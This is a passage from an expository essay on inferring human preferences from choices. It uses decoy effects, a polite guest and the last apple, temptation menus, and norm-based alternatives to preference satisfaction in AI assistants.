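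A learner could estimate the effect of decoys from choices whose rewards are known. Suppose people have to pick the larger of two rectangles that are actually equal, and a decoy raises the share choosing one of them from 50% to 59%. The learner could infer that decoys multiply the odds of choosing the option they favor by about 1.4. If a customer buys the cheap beer 55% of the time when a decoy favors it, removing this effect lowers the figure to 46%, so the learner would infer a slight preference for the good beer. This assumes that decoys affect choices of rectangles and beers equally, which is doubtful because their effect varies so much with presentation. For the apple guest, it is hard to think of a comparable task where everyone agrees on the right answer.

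Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to derive biases from limits on thinking. On this view, called resource rationality, people make good use of the time and mental effort they have. Someone who acts out of habit, for instance, may be saving the effort of making a new plan. A learner that assumes this gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach may avoid the problem with simplicity, because it looks for explanations in which the person is trying to achieve something.

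One test is to give people more time or raise the stakes. If the decoy effect is a shortcut, it should then shrink, whereas a polite guest should still leave the last apple after thinking about it. But the test could mislead. Students in Simonson's study showed a larger decoy effect when they expected classmates to evaluate their choices, although this presumably gave them more reason to think carefully. Thinking longer could also lead a guest to abandon a rule that had seemed obvious.

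Armstrong and Mindermann raise a deeper objection to the version that treats biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems. This version assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann consider certainly false.

### Ranking only what choices never contradict

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for a person without separating the reward from the planner. Their criterion ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

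The guest takes nothing from a bowl with one apple but takes an apple from a bowl with two, so the criterion doesn't rank either choice above the other. It also leaves the two beers unranked. This is cautious, but it gives a robot no guidance in either case. The criterion can still rank options that people consistently reject. For example, if the guest never takes a rotten apple, taking nothing ranks above taking it. But a single mistake can remove a ranking, and with enough data a Boltzmann-rational chooser would contradict every ranking.

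Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an observer set aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way before crossing the road, but this doesn't mean they want to be hit by a car. The good beer ranks above the cheap one if we set aside purchases made when a decoy was present. If we set aside refusals of a lone apple, an apple ranks above nothing, and a robot that followed this ranking would take the last apple.

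Evidence that someone misunderstood has to come from something other than their choices. In the rectangle task, people may misjudge the areas, but a customer who can see each beer's price and rating needn't be wrong about any fact, so the customer's choice may not be a mistake.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a similar criticism in 2016 of what they call preference purification, in which economists try to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of errors. This assumes that a rational self with stable preferences exists behind the errors, and they argued that psychology gives no good reason to believe in one. A customer who reasoned perfectly might still have no settled view on whether better beer is worth another 80 cents, in which case removing the decoy's effect would not reveal a true preference.

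This objection is weaker for choices between rectangles, where the goal is clear, than for choices between beers. It is also weaker when people reject their own choices, as a smoker who wants to quit does.

### What choices between menus reveal

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) studies people who regret giving in to temptation. Its example is a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but occasionally eats them. A robot that treats each lapse as evidence of what the dieter wants might try to help by moving the biscuits to the kitchen table.

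She used a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which a person first picks a menu and later picks an item from it. Each item x has a commitment utility c(x), which is its value without temptation, and a temptation utility t(x). When choosing from a menu, the person takes the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). When choosing between menus, the person values menu A at

U(A) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x), where both maximums are over the items in A.

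The second term is the amount by which temptation lowers the menu's value. It applies even when the person resists, because resisting takes effort. A menu containing only x is worth exactly c(x).

The table shows two people who both eat cake whenever it is available, because c + t is 4 for salad and 6 for cake in both cases:

| | Salad: c, t | Cake: c, t | Value of salad-only menu | Value of cake-only menu | Value of menu with both |
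|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person tempted by cake | 4, 0 | 1, 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Person tempted by salad | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The first would choose a restaurant that serves no cake, and the second would choose one that serves no salad. Milli proves that any record of what someone consumes also fits a person with exactly the opposite commitment utilities. (The construction in her proof has a sign error that preserves the original ranking, but changing the sign fixes it.)

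A learner can distinguish these people by having them compare the menu with both items to the salad-only menu and to the cake-only menu. The first person prefers the salad-only menu and is indifferent between the other two. The second prefers the cake-only menu, then the menu with both, then the salad-only menu. Milli shows that a learner can recover a person's whole ranking of menus from such comparisons. This is feasible because a menu's value depends only on the item the person would consume and the most tempting item. With ten items, the 1,023 possible menus therefore have at most 55 different values.

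The method depends on people foreseeing their own temptation. Evans and colleagues describe a naive diner who walks past the doughnut shop on the way to a café, wrongly expecting to resist. If asked beforehand, this diner might see no reason to avoid menus with doughnuts.

The model also doesn't fit the apple guest. One of its axioms is that removing an option a person doesn't take can't make that person worse off, but the guest can politely eat an apple only if another one stays in the bowl. Choices between menus are still informative, because the dieter would prefer a menu without the cake, while the guest would prefer one that keeps the second apple. We could also tell the beer customer how decoys work and ask whether they would rather shop without one.

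### Checking a choice against other values

A person's other values can also suggest whether a choice was a mistake. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies in a shop. If we already know that Ben hates anchovies, he probably meant to pick up something else, such as tuna.

De Font-Reaulx argues that people want many things because those things help them get other things they want, so a learner can infer one value from another. Suppose catching flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, even if she has never had the chance to get one. An ordinary reward function might assign a value to being vaccinated without representing why she wants it.

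This gives the learner a reason to treat the guest and the customer differently. If the guest also holds doors open and lets others go first, leaving the last apple serves a value that shows in the guest's other behavior. It is harder to find a value of the customer's that the cheap beer serves better when a worse one is also available. But the customer might value choices that are easy to justify, and a learner that searches hard enough may find a purpose for almost any bias.

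De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value rests on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, should the system help them get what they want now, or what they would want if they knew the risks?

### Evaluating, weighing and deciding

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of choice. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as taste and politeness, and then weighs these evaluations against each other, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides what to do.

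The apple guest's behaviour fits the first stage, because taking an apple is ruder when it is the last one. A decoy could affect the second stage by making price seem more important than quality. Someone who grabs the wrong can has made a mistake at the third. Separating these stages gives a learner more specific hypotheses than a single reward does, but it doesn't determine which changes are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow people to weigh their values differently in different contexts, which can be reasonable. They also acknowledge that choices alone may reveal too little about what people mean by standards such as helpfulness, and suggest using language models to fill in some of that meaning.

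### Should the system follow preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems should follow norms that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect the user's values, help the user make an informed choice, admit when it doesn't know which option is better, and avoid harming others.

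This makes it less urgent to tell a mistake from a value in everyday cases. A shopping assistant can point out that one beer is worse than another at the same price, then let the customer decide. A robot waiter can offer the last apple without putting it on the guest's plate. Neither has to know the person's true reward, though the shopping assistant still needs some idea of which information would help the customer and which would manipulate them.

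One objection is that people disagree about norms and some norms are bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that oppressive norms can shape what people want. They also warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on the majority's judgement will probably cause harm.

Some argue that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, its users can follow their own norms. Where it does affect others, its designers could use norms that people would accept in a fair negotiation, even if no negotiation takes place. This would exclude some bad but popular norms. But designers would have to decide what counts as fair and what people would accept, which again requires a normative assumption they can't infer from behaviour.

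Suppose a guest leaves the last apple because her family expects women to let men eat first. She could make exactly the same choices as a guest who leaves it out of consideration for others. A robot that respects her values should treat the rule differently depending on whether she endorses it, but she may not feel free to tell it at the table. If the robot can't find out, it can still put more apples in the bowl.
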